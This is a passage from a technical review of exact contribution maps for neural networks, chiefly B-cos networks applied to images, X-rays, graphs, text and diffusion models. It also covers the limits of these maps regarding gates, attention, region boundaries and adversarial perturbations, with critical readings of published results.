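| 1.75 | 93.7% |
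| 2 | 93.2% |
| 2.25 | 92.6% |
| 2.5 | 92.4% |

Scores in the pointing game rose substantially as B increased, and the rows of W(x) looked more and more like the horse or car in the image. Raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

On ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues converted standard architectures and trained them with two recipes, one lasting 90 epochs (passes through the data) and the other 600. The last column gives the pointing score of Integrated Gradients on the ordinary version of each network.

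| B-cos network | Epochs | Top-1 accuracy | Change from ordinary version | Pointing score | Integrated Gradients, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 90 | 76.6% | −0.5 | 93.4% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 600 | 79.5% | −1.4 | 86.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 80.2% | −2.1 | 85.3% | 29.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% | 23.1% |
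| ConvNeXt-Base | 600 | 79.7% | −4.4 | 81.4% | 26.8% |

These results date from 2023, so the gaps between B-cos and ordinary models are more informative than the absolute accuracies. The gaps are small for older architectures and wider for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design whose ordinary Base version reached 84.1%. Böhle and colleagues note that other researchers had carefully tuned the 600-epoch recipe for ordinary ConvNeXt models, and expect similar tuning to help the B-cos versions. Longer training made the B-cos ResNet-50 more accurate but made its maps worse, lowering its pointing score by four points.

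Much of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from removing the biases. The B-cos ResNet-50 was 2.4 points more accurate than the corresponding bias-free ordinary network from the third section, and the B-cos ResNet-101 was 6.2 points more accurate.

The maps improved partly because of the network and partly because of the choice of matrix. On the B-cos ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 57.5%, about twice its score on the ordinary network but far below the 90.2% of the dynamic weights. If a network's output scales with its input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals the true Jacobian times the input. It would then fully explain the same logit as the dynamic weights, and the 33-point gap would come entirely from how the two matrices divide that logit among the inputs.

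Grad-CAM, which weights the activation maps of a late layer by their gradients, also scored well, but it explains only the layers above that layer, and its maps are much coarser. The B-cos maps scored even higher when Böhle and colleagues counted only the roughly 11,300 pixels with the largest contributions, about 2.5% of the grid.

Vision transformers needed a different procedure because attention connects all the cells of a grid from the first layer. Böhle and colleagues used 2-by-2 grids, where chance is 25%, and moved the network across the grid in overlapping windows. They also tested versions with four convolutional layers before the first attention layer.

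| B-cos transformer | Top-1 accuracy | Change from ordinary version | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% |
| Small | 69.2% | −5.2 | 72.1% |
| Base | 74.4% | −0.9 | 74.6% |
| Tiny, with convolutions | 67.3% | −5.3 | 86.8% |
| Base, with convolutions | 77.1% | +0.3 | 86.5% |

Small transformers lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost almost none. The convolutional layers improved both accuracy and localisation. Böhle and colleagues suggest that without them, attention mixes patches that look alike but belong to different things. Attention rollout, an older method that multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, scored 25% on average because its map is the same for every class.

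### Faithful maps that looked wrong

Some B-cos classifiers used the image border as a substitute for biases, as the third section described. In a ResNet-18, the maps for every class highlighted the top edge of the image. Böhle and colleagues suspect the loss caused this, because binary cross-entropy with 1,000 classes rewards low logits for 999 of them on each image.

When Böhle and colleagues retrained the network with different targets for the wrong classes, its maps focused on the object. The evidence consists of example pictures, but it illustrates the difference between faithfulness and plausibility, since the original maps were already faithful and making them plausible required a different network.

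Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, found a similar problem. Their maps contained a grid pattern that made them unsuitable for clinical use. The pattern came from layers that shrink an image by keeping only every second position. If a row of activations alternates between 1 and 0, these layers keep either all the ones or all the zeros, so a fine pattern turns into a false uniform area. This is called aliasing. The distortions are part of the computation, so they enter the dynamic weights and appear in the map.

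Arya and colleagues tried two ways to remove fine detail before discarding positions. BlurPool blurs the activations, and ASAP removes their high frequencies. Both removed the visible grid.

Whether the cleaned maps locate disease better than other methods depends on the measure. Radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia, and Arya and colleagues computed two scores from them. One is the share of a map's positive contributions inside the boxes. The other keeps the pixels above half of the map's range and measures how much they overlap with the boxes. For ResNet-50, the averages over 15 runs were:

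| Network | Explanation | Share inside boxes | Overlap with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Grad-CAM | 16.3% | 4.4% |
| B-cos | Contribution map | 24.1% | 4.7% |
| B-cos | Grad-CAM | 17.6% | 17.3% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | Contribution map | 20.1% | 10.6% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | Grad-CAM | 14.8% | 15.7% |
| B-cos with ASAP | Contribution map | 21.1% | 9.6% |
| B-cos with ASAP | Grad-CAM | 15.2% | 22.9% |

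Contribution maps had a larger share of their evidence inside the boxes, but Grad-CAM maps overlapped more with the boxes. Overlap favours smooth maps, because a broad blob can fill a box while a detailed map often has only a few pixels above half its range. Removing the grid doubled the overlap of the contribution maps but slightly lowered the share inside the boxes. The contrast was starker with ConvNeXt-Base, where Grad-CAM on the ordinary network had an overlap of 18.7%, compared with 2.0% for the contribution maps of the ASAP version. Arya and colleagues write that their maps localise significantly better than Grad-CAM, but their overlap scores don't support that as a general claim.

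The diagnoses were about as good as those of ordinary networks. B-cos ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 80.5%, against 83.5% for the ordinary version, but it detected 74.8% of the pneumonia cases instead of 50.6%. This gain in recall depended on training with extra pneumonia images. Without them, the recall of the two networks differed by at most about two points.

Arya and colleagues also trained ImageNet classifiers from scratch, running each training once. B-cos ResNet-50 reached 72.2% accuracy and the ordinary version 70.4%, while B-cos DenseNet-121 reached 66.8% and the ordinary version 67.8%. These figures are below the published ones for both designs, but they are consistent with Böhle and colleagues' finding that B-cos versions of such architectures lose little accuracy.

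### Tracing concepts through a classifier

A contribution map shows which pixels supported a class but not which features the network detected there. Any hidden unit in a B-cos network also has an exact map, so Böhle and colleagues could examine intermediate layers. In a DenseNet-121 they found units that responded to bicycle wheels, red beaks and faces with headgear, across different colours, sizes and poses.

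Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, used this to break predictions down into concepts. They insert a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. Their dictionaries contain 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 are active at any image position. The later layers receive only the rewritten activations, so the logit depends on the image only through the concepts.

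The autoencoder's encoder has no biases, so the composition rule applies twice. The logit is a sum of concept contributions, and each concept's activation is a sum of pixel contributions. For a picture of a school bus, an early concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit. Circuit tracing, described in the fourth section, needs error terms to match the original model. FaCT needs none because it uses the simplified version as the classifier. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks.

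Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. The top logit and overall accuracy fell faster when concepts were ranked by contribution than when they were ranked by gradients or by Sobol indices, which measure how much varying a concept changes the output. At an early layer, accuracy fell sharply after a few deletions because a small group of concepts contributed to every decision. Contributions still gave the best ranking when they did not delete this group.

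The FaCT paper also measured whether each concept stands for the same thing in different images. For every image, it averaged the features that DINOv2, a separate vision model, computes for the pixels in the concept's map. It then compared these averages across images and subtracted the score of a random concept. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, and the individual channels of a B-cos network scored 0.09. This test needs no human labels, but it relies on DINOv2's features to measure similarity.

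In one study, 38 volunteers found FaCT's concepts far easier to interpret than individual channels. Adding the contribution maps to the example images raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. The published comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps. Items selected for low scores tend to score higher when someone else rates them, so some of this increase may be due to chance.

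In one example, a classifier mistook a basketball picture for volleyball. The two pixel contribution maps did not explain why, but the concept contributions showed that balls, jerseys and bare limbs supported both classes.

### Graphs

Groß and colleagues tested B-cos graph networks on three datasets with known rationales. In BA-2Motif, the label depends on which of two five-node shapes is attached to a random graph. In Di-Halo-Benzene, which they built, the label depends on which halogen atoms are attached to a benzene ring and where. MNIST-75sp represents handwritten digits as graphs of small image patches, and the rationale is every patch that is not black.

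The table compares the contribution maps with three other methods. GNNExplainer searches for the edges that most affect a trained network's prediction, Integrated Gradients was covered in earlier sections, and GSAT is a network that learns to select part of the graph while it learns the task. The table gives the overlap with the rationale and, in brackets, the time per explanation in milliseconds.

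| Method | BA-2Motif | Di-Halo-Benzene | MNIST-75sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 (291) | 0.36 (316) | 0.34 (327) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 (61) | 0.83 (71) | 0.63 (78) |
| GSAT | 0.57 (0.4) | 0.48 (0.4) | 0.61 (0.7) |
| B-cos | 0.84 (0.6) | 0.96 (1.2) | 0.91 (0.9) |

The B-cos maps had the highest overlap on all three datasets. They were also hundreds of times faster than GNNExplainer because they need just one forward and one backward pass. GSAT was slightly faster still, as it needs only a forward pass.

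The molecule dataset is the most convincing of the three because the label depends on both the atoms and their positions, so a network that ignored either could not reach full accuracy. On MNIST-75sp, ranking the patches by brightness would give a perfect overlap without any knowledge of the network. The score there shows that the maps pick out the digit, but not that they identify the strokes that distinguish one digit from another.

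Prediction quality was mixed. The F1 score combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | B-cos | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PATTERN (artificial networks) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
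| NCI1 (activity against lung cancer) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MolHIV (activity against HIV) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The losses occurred on NCI1 and MolHIV, the two collections of real molecules, where a chemist might want an explanation. Groß and colleagues write that B-cos and GSAT trailed the ordinary network by similar margins there, but on NCI1 B-cos trailed by eight points and GSAT by two. They also couldn't reproduce GSAT's published accuracy with their network design, so its scores may understate how well the method performs. The three datasets on which B-cos matched or beat the baselines in explanation do not include either collection, because nobody knows the true rationales for these molecules. It remains untested whether the maps are equally good where accuracy is lower.

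Raising B affected these graph networks differently than the image classifiers with MaxOut. The graph networks have no other nonlinearity, so their update steps are linear at B = 1. Increasing B from 1 to 2 raised the F1 score on NCI1 from 0.58 to 0.70, and higher values of B lowered it slightly. On the datasets with rationales, the chance that a rationale node ranked above another node kept rising, to about 95% at B = 2 and nearly 100% at B = 3.

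### Text classifiers

Wang and colleagues converted BERT and two related models for three tasks: sorting news by topic (AG News), judging film reviews (IMDB) and detecting toxic posts (HateXplain). BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell from 94.1% to 89.9%, but additional training on general text before the task raised it to 91.8%. They describe the loss on the other two tasks as about one point, although their detailed HateXplain results show BERT falling from 80.8% to 78.6%.

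They evaluated the explanations with the two removal measures and a text version of the pointing game. This version joins two passages from different classes and measures the share of each class's positive evidence that lies in that class's passage, so chance is 50%. The table compares the B-cos maps with the strongest alternatives. DecompX follows each token's share of the computation through the layers, and Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by masking random sets of tokens.

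| Explanation | Comprehensiveness: AG News, IMDB, HateXplain | Pointing score: AG News, IMDB, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| DecompX, ordinary BERT | 52.2, 57.9, 44.9 | 84.5, 63.3, 66.8 |
| Shapley sampling, ordinary BERT | 44.0, 58.3, 44.9 | 82.9, 71.3, 67.2 |
| LIME, B-cos BERT | 58.0, 70.1, 40.8 | 79.3, 60.0, 59.1 |
| Contribution map, B-cos BERT | 64.2, 75.3, 59.7 | 87.9, 70.3, 77.6 |

The contribution maps also had the best sufficiency on all three tasks. Their scores were all negative, which means the classifier became more confident when it saw only the important tokens.

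Wang and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they call their explanations consistently more faithful than the alternatives. Shapley sampling won the pointing game on IMDB with one of the three models, and DecompX won it on AG News with another, RoBERTa, by 90.4 to 86.6. On HateXplain, Shapley sampling scored marginally better on comprehensiveness when applied to the B-cos version of RoBERTa.

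Comparisons between different networks also need care, because a network that reacts more strongly to masking gets a higher comprehensiveness score with any reasonable ranking. On IMDB, input times gradient scored 18.3 for ordinary BERT and 61.7 for B-cos BERT. Comparisons within B-cos BERT are fairer, and the contribution maps also scored best in those.

The experiments with different values of B help separate the effect of alignment from the effects of the other changes. Entropy measures how widely an explanation spreads over the tokens. All figures are for HateXplain.

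| Network | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Pointing score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 78.6% | 55.1 | 69.8 | 3.09 |
| B = 1.25 | 79.2% | 59.0 | 77.3 | 2.79 |
| B = 1.5 | 78.1% | 59.6 | 77.8 | 2.58 |
| B = 2 | 77.5% | 54.4 | 76.8 | 2.28 |
| B = 2.5 | 73.6% | 27.1 | 77.3 | 1.89 |

Wang and colleagues extracted the same kind of map from ordinary BERT, leaving out its bias remainder, and measured a comprehensiveness of 44.9 and a pointing score of 70.2. Compared with this baseline, comprehensiveness was about 10 points higher at B = 1, where there is no extra pressure to align, and rose by less than 5 more at B = 1.5. The pointing score didn't improve until B exceeded 1. Alignment seems to have helped mainly with finding the right passage, while the other changes, such as removing biases and using a different loss, explain most of the gain in comprehensiveness.

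Comprehensiveness collapsed at B = 2.5 because the maps became too sparse. Most tokens had contributions close to zero, so their ranking meant little.

A higher B did not improve alignment in every unit. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine between weights and inputs in all the B-cos layers for 100 posts. Alignment was generally higher at B = 1.5 than at B = 1 or in ordinary BERT. At B = 2.5, the best-aligned pairs had higher cosines than in any other model, but some pairs had very low ones. Wang and colleagues think some weights specialise in particular patterns and fit other inputs badly. Some of the resulting outputs are strongly negative, so the gate of the next activation function, a GELU, is close to zero. This would also explain the sparse maps.

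Five students of computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations of 50 predictions on a five-point scale. They rated the B-cos explanations as significantly easier to understand, and closer to their own reasoning, than three alternatives. These ratings measure plausibility. The students saw only examples on which both networks predicted the same label.

The maps were also faster to compute and needed less memory than other explanation methods. Explaining 100 film reviews took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.76 for DecompX, 6.8 for LIME and 37 for Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT. They used 2.8 gigabytes of memory, while the other methods used at least 22.

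A map can suggest a direct test of a classifier's mistake. The classifier with B = 1.5 labelled a post criticising racism as toxic with 92.5% confidence, and the map gave most of the credit to the word "blacks". When Wang and colleagues replaced this word with "whites", the confidence fell to 8.9%. The map had correctly identified a word that the classifier was wrong to rely on.

### Image generators

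In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, researchers at ETH Zürich extended the approach from classifiers to a network that generates images from text. They rebuilt the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with B-cos layers and trained it on 100,000 captioned pictures of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. The explanation assigns each word of the prompt a share of the generated image.

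This explanation is incomplete because the network also receives a noisy image and the current time step, which act as biases relative to the prompt. To see how much was missing, the researchers multiplied W(x) by the prompt and compared the result with the generated image. The reconstruction was too dark. Each pixel has six colour values, made up of three pairs of a value and its complement, and the researchers restored the brightness by rescaling each pair to add up to 1. For an image of a penguin with a green hat, the mean squared error after rescaling was 0.0045, a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range. This figure understates how much of the computation the map leaves out, because rescaling cancels any loss that affects both values of a pair equally.

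Averaged over the dataset's captions, words for visible things had the largest shares, with 30.1% for "muffins" and 27.8% for "flamingo", compared with 3.0% for "a" and 1.3% for "stock". When the network failed to draw a shark, the word "shark" had a share of 0.18%. The researchers suggest using low shares to detect images that don't match their prompts, but they haven't measured how often this would work. A large share doesn't guarantee a match, because the network may link a word to the wrong thing, such as "flamingo" to a purple cloud.

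The images were worse than those of an ordinary diffusion model trained the same way. Another B-cos version made better images by predicting the noise in an image instead of the clean image, but its maps captured much less of the computation. In one example, a penguin's orange beak was blue in the reconstruction. This version also used Stable Diffusion's standard text encoder, which mixes information between tokens and pads every prompt to 77 tokens. In the researchers' example, the padding received about 45% of the credit.

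## What the map leaves out: how the input chose it

A contribution map divides the output among the features after the input has set the network's gates. It does not measure how each feature affected the gates, so a feature that determines whether another feature affects the output can have a contribution of zero.

### A feature that only opens a gate

Take the bias-free network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂).

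At (1, 5) both units are on. The output is 6 − 5 = 1 and the row is (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), so the first feature contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If the second feature drops to −5, both units turn off and the output is 0.

| Input | Units on | Row | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | both | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (1, −0.4) | first only | (1, 1) | 1 and −0.4 | 0.6 |
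| (1, −5) | none | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Comparing the maps at (1, 5) and (1, −5) still leaves out how the input chose each map. Only the second feature changes between these inputs, but the first feature's contribution falls from 1 to 0 while the second's stays at 0.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also give 1 and 0 at (1, 5) if the baseline is zero, because f(1, 0) is 1. With (0, −5) as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both features have changed. Whether the second feature matters depends on the value we compare it with, and a contribution map involves no such comparison.

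OpenBox, which the second section described, adds the inequalities that bound the linear region. Here they are x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₂ > 0, so the second feature appears in the explanation. But a large network has an inequality for every hidden unit, and each one can involve every pixel. The inequalities also show only where the row (1, 0) applies, not what the network outputs elsewhere.

### How much the gates carry

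If the gates held little information about the task, this omission would matter less. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, measured how much they hold by separating the gates from the weights. They write the output as a sum over paths,

f(x) = Σₚ φₚ(x)vₚ,

where vₚ is the product of the weights on path p. The neural path feature φₚ(x) is the value of the input at the start of the path if every unit on the path is on, and zero otherwise. In the example above, three paths have nonzero weights. At (1, 5) they carry 1, 5 and −5, so the second feature's contribution of zero is the sum of two large terms that cancel.

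Lakshminarayanan and Singh then built a pair of networks with the same architecture. The first processes the image and records which of its units are on. The second processes the same image but uses the first network's gates instead of its own. They froze the first network, either untrained or already trained, and trained the second network's weights from scratch. The table gives test accuracies for two training algorithms, SGD and Adam.

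| Data and network | Random gates | Gates from a trained network | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 95.9% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 58.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling, Adam | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% |

They conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is in its gates. The last row supports this, because the trained gates close about 95% of the gap between random gates and the ordinary network, but in the second row they close only about half. Weights trained with random gates also reach 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so much of the task doesn't require learned gates.

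In a follow-up, *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) gave the second network a constant input of 1 instead of the image, and its performance did not degrade. In this setup, the image affects the output only by setting the gates, so a map that holds the gates fixed assigns nothing to the pixels. They also removed the activation functions from the network that sets the gates, so each gate depended on a linear function of the image. This version kept more than 83.5% of the performance of state-of-the-art networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Explicitising The Implicit Intrepretability of Deep Neural Networks Via Duality* (2022) concludes that interpreting such networks requires focusing on what the gating network learns.

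These experiments show that gates can hold the information needed for a task, but not that they do so in every network, because ordinary classifiers use the same weights to set the gates and to compute the output. The matrix W(x) also reflects the gates, since they determine which paths it includes, but it does not show which features set them.

### Why a token received attention

Attention weights in a transformer raise the same problem. In the fourth section's two-token example, the scores 2 and 4 gave attention weights of 0.119 and 0.881. With these weights frozen, the map shows what each token contributed, but not why the second token received most of the attention.

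Kamath and colleagues, in Anthropic's 2025 follow-up to circuit tracing, explain the scores themselves. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, and each of these is linear in its token's vector once the normalisation is fixed. If we write both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes

Σₛ,ₜ aₛbₜmₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of feature s at the attending token, bₜ is the activation of feature t at the other token, and the trained matrices determine mₛₜ. Each term belongs to a pair of features. For example, a model that has read "Ada Lovelace" and later meets "Ada" again could find the surname by matching a feature for "Ada" at the current token with a feature for "follows Ada" at the earlier one.

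The credit for each term still belongs to the pair of features, and dividing it between them requires a further rule, as it did for the product x₁x₂. The softmax also makes attention weights depend on the differences between scores. The ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores, and in the two-token example this ratio is e² ≈ 7.4. A pair of features that raises every score by the same amount has no effect on attention, so an explanation has to compare the chosen token's score with the other tokens' scores.

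### How far one map reaches

A map is more useful if it also holds for similar inputs. Lee and colleagues measured how far from an input the map still holds, using a four-layer network that classified 98% of MNIST test images correctly. No two of the 10,000 test images shared a region or a Jacobian. The median distance from an image to the nearest boundary of its region was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than changing a single pixel by a sixth of one grey level.

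To enlarge the regions, they add a penalty for each hidden unit with pre-activation z:

‖∇z‖² + C max(0, 1 − |z|).

The first term makes z change slowly with the image, and the second keeps z at least 1 away from zero, where the unit switches. Together they raise |z|/‖∇z‖, the distance from the image to that unit's boundary. Lee and colleagues average the penalty over many units because penalising only the nearest boundary gives a large network too little to learn from.

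| Training on MNIST | Accuracy | Regions containing test images | Median distance to a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 |
| With the penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 |
| With the penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 |

The regions grew considerably, but nearly every image still had its own region. At C = 1, some regions contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7.

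The gain was smaller for photographs. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on the Caltech-256 photographs. Exact distances required too much computation, so they searched near each test image for the largest change in the gradient of the correct class. The penalty reduced the median of this change by 6% and its maximum over all images by 29%, without reducing accuracy.

When a boundary is close, a tiny change to the input can reverse an explanation. The three-unit network from the second section outputs 2.03 at (1.01, 1), with contributions of 3.03 and −1. At (1, 1.01) it outputs 2.04, with contributions of −2 and 4.04. Two 2019 papers, by Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al., showed that small perturbations to an image classifier's input can also substantially change the maps of several methods, including gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, while barely changing the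 output.

Someone can also manipulate an explanation by changing the model. Anders and colleagues showed in 2020 that for any classifier, one can construct another that behaves the same on the data but has very different explanation maps. For example, suppose the second and third features are equal in all the data. The linear models x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ − 100x₃ then make identical predictions, but the second has two large contributions that cancel. Both maps are exact, and they differ because the models would respond differently to inputs where the two features are unequal, which never occur in the data.

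Equally good models can rank correlated features differently, even if nobody intends to deceive. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking faithful to each model must then change when one model replaces another, unless it leaves some features unranked. A computer has checked the four-line proof.

### Measuring how the map changes

In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, published in September 2026, Marco Armenta studies these changes with a single matrix that includes the bias remainder:

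M(x) = [J(x) diag(x) | c(x)].

Here diag(x) is a diagonal matrix of the input values, so the columns before the last hold the contribution maps for all classes. The last column, c(x), is the bias remainder. Each row sums to a logit. Armenta calls M(x) the knowledge matrix. For an ImageNet classifier, it has 1,000 rows and 150,529 columns. For the three-unit network with a bias, at the input (2, 1), it is [6, −1 | 2].

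Dividing each contribution by its feature's value recovers the local function, here 3x₁ − x₂ + 2. This works for any ReLU network if no feature is zero. Two networks that compute the same function near x have the same matrix there, even if their architectures differ, provided x isn't on a region boundary of either network. On a boundary, the matrices can differ. For example, the network ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1 always equals x, but its matrix at x = 1 is [0 | 1], while the identity's is [1 | 0].

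Hidden activations do not have this property. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes its activation but not the network's function. Armenta rescaled the units of three ImageNet classifiers this way and compared the activations before and after with eight standard similarity measures. None gave a perfect match, although two measures outside the test would have. Since M(x) has the same shape for every ImageNet classifier, it can also be used to compare architectures directly. ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet were the closest of the three pairs by the distance between their matrices, but the least similar by a measure based on activations. Armenta claims only that the matrix makes such a comparison possible, not that it ranks the pairs better.

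Even a complete description of the local function doesn't show where that function stops applying. For example, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x) both have the matrix [0 | 0] for inputs between −1 and 0, but at 0.75 the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.75.

Following the matrix along a line between two inputs recovers some of what a single map omits. Armenta separates the total change into a smooth part, which builds up inside the regions, and jumps at the boundaries. The jumps at each boundary sum to zero across a row because the output is continuous. Suppose we lower x₂ from 5 to −5 in this section's first example while x₁ stays at 1. The output falls only between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = −1, where the row is (1, 1), so the smooth part assigns the whole change of −1 to the second feature, the only one that changed. At x₂ = −1 the contributions jump from (1, −1) to (0, 0), which adds −1 to the first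 feature and +1 to the second. The smooth part equals Integrated Gradients from the starting input to the final one.

Armenta also splits any change in the matrix, ΔM, into a part that the logits show and a part Q that they don't. The visible part spreads the change in each logit equally over that row's d + 1 columns, and the rows of Q add up to zero. The two parts are at right angles, so

‖ΔM‖² = ‖Δf‖²/(d + 1) + ‖Q‖²,

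where Δf is the change in the logits. For images, the factor d + 1 makes the visible share tiny even for simple changes. Armenta therefore reports the coherence, A = ‖Δf‖²/‖ΔM‖², which is exactly 1 when a single pixel changes and no unit switches. It can exceed 1 when the effects of several pixels reinforce one another, and it falls below 1 when they cancel. For the step from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) in the three-unit network, A is about 0.000002.

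Armenta computed A for adversarial examples from six attacks, with 200 pairs of original and altered images for each attack and network. The table gives medians over the usable pairs.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Square | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| CW | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| FGSM | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 0.100 | 0.216 | 0.203 |
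| APGD | 0.113 | 0.192 | 0.228 |

All the medians are below 0.23. A coherence of 0.23 means the matrix moved about twice as far as the logits, and 0.01 means ten times as far. Most of an attack's effect on the map therefore didn't show in the logits. The differences between attacks mainly reflect how far they push the prediction. DeepFool stops once the class changes, while PGD and APGD continue to the limit of the allowed perturbation. On two older networks, AlexNet and VGG, the median for PGD was above 1, so low coherence is not a general property of attacks. Armenta treats A as a description and doesn't propose it as a way to detect attacks.

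Boundary crossings may explain the low values. In a small test on VGG with three attacks, pairs of images that differed in more gates had lower coherence, after controlling for the change in the logits. The rank correlations were between −0.30 and −0.34. Armenta still calls the explanation a conjecture.

### Two uses that failed

Leblanc and colleagues proposed in 2024 using the knowledge matrix, which captures the network's local function exactly, to detect adversarial examples. Armenta compared it with the activations of the last hidden layer, using an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, 16 attacks and six standard detectors. The activations did better with five of the six detectors. With the best detector for each representation, they also did better on all 16 attacks, with an average score of 0.918 against 0.798 for the matrix, where 0.5 is chance.

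The other test used counterfactual explanations, which explain a prediction by showing a changed input that would receive a different one. For three ImageNet networks, Armenta used the local map to calculate the smallest total pixel change that should raise a target class's logit above the original class's, while keeping all pixel values valid. In all 54 cases, the changed image landed in a different linear region, and the network never made the predicted switch.

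Gradients can still guide changes to an image despite this failure. PGD does this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one, whereas Armenta's procedure took one large step. Minimising the total change also favours altering a few pixels as much as possible, and the calculated changes did reach the limits of the pixel range. A method that crosses regions one at a time might succeed, but it would use a sequence of maps instead of the one that explains the original prediction.

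### From an exact sum to a useful answer

Users often want to know how a prediction would change if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that completeness doesn't help answer this question and can make it harder to answer. Their theorem covers methods that are complete relative to a baseline and "linear", meaning that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

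Suppose a user tries to tell from an attribution whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let the sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case probabilities of answering correctly for the two kinds of model. If the models can take a wide enough range of shapes, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing.

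A complete attribution doesn't determine how the output responds to a change in the input, even with only one feature. Let g(x) = x, and let h(x) be 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a zero baseline any complete method must assign 1 to the feature at x = 1 for both. But raising x from 1 increases g and decreases h. With one feature, the attribution must equal the output at x minus the output at the baseline, and a model can have that same difference with any slope at x.

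The theorem doesn't directly cover the contribution maps of ReLU networks. Without biases, these networks can't represent all the function shapes the proof needs. With biases they can, but the contributions then leave out the bias remainder and are no longer complete. At x = 1, the contribution map for h is −1 with a remainder of 2, and the negative sign correctly answers the user's question. For a positive feature in a ReLU network, the contribution always has the same sign as the derivative, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the derivative answers questions about small enough changes. The map's additivity doesn't help here. The map is informative because it contains the Jacobian.

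Maps that aren't Jacobians don't have this safeguard. For example, the second feature of the B-cos unit in the sixth section had a contribution of zero, even though raising that feature lowered the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions work better on trained networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. They then checked whether attributions could predict if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, and in which direction it changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. This may be because a 10% change in one pixel can easily cross many boundaries, given the distances reported by Lee and colleagues.

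One can reply that an exact map is meant only to show how much of the output came from each feature, given the gates that this input set. In a ReLU network, it also shows how the output would respond to changes too small to switch any unit. At (1, 5), the contributions of 1 and 0 are correct for both purposes. This reply defends the map's accuracy but limits its use. A doctor who wants to know whether a classifier would still diagnose pneumonia without a watermark on the X-ray is asking about a different input, which may set different gates.

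Assigning contributions to groups of features avoids some misreadings. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that group contributions can represent certain very simple functions with one group of correlated features that single-feature contributions can't. In this section's first example, the two features would together receive a contribution of 1 at (1, 5). This wouldn't suggest that the second feature is irrelevant, though it also wouldn't show what that feature does.

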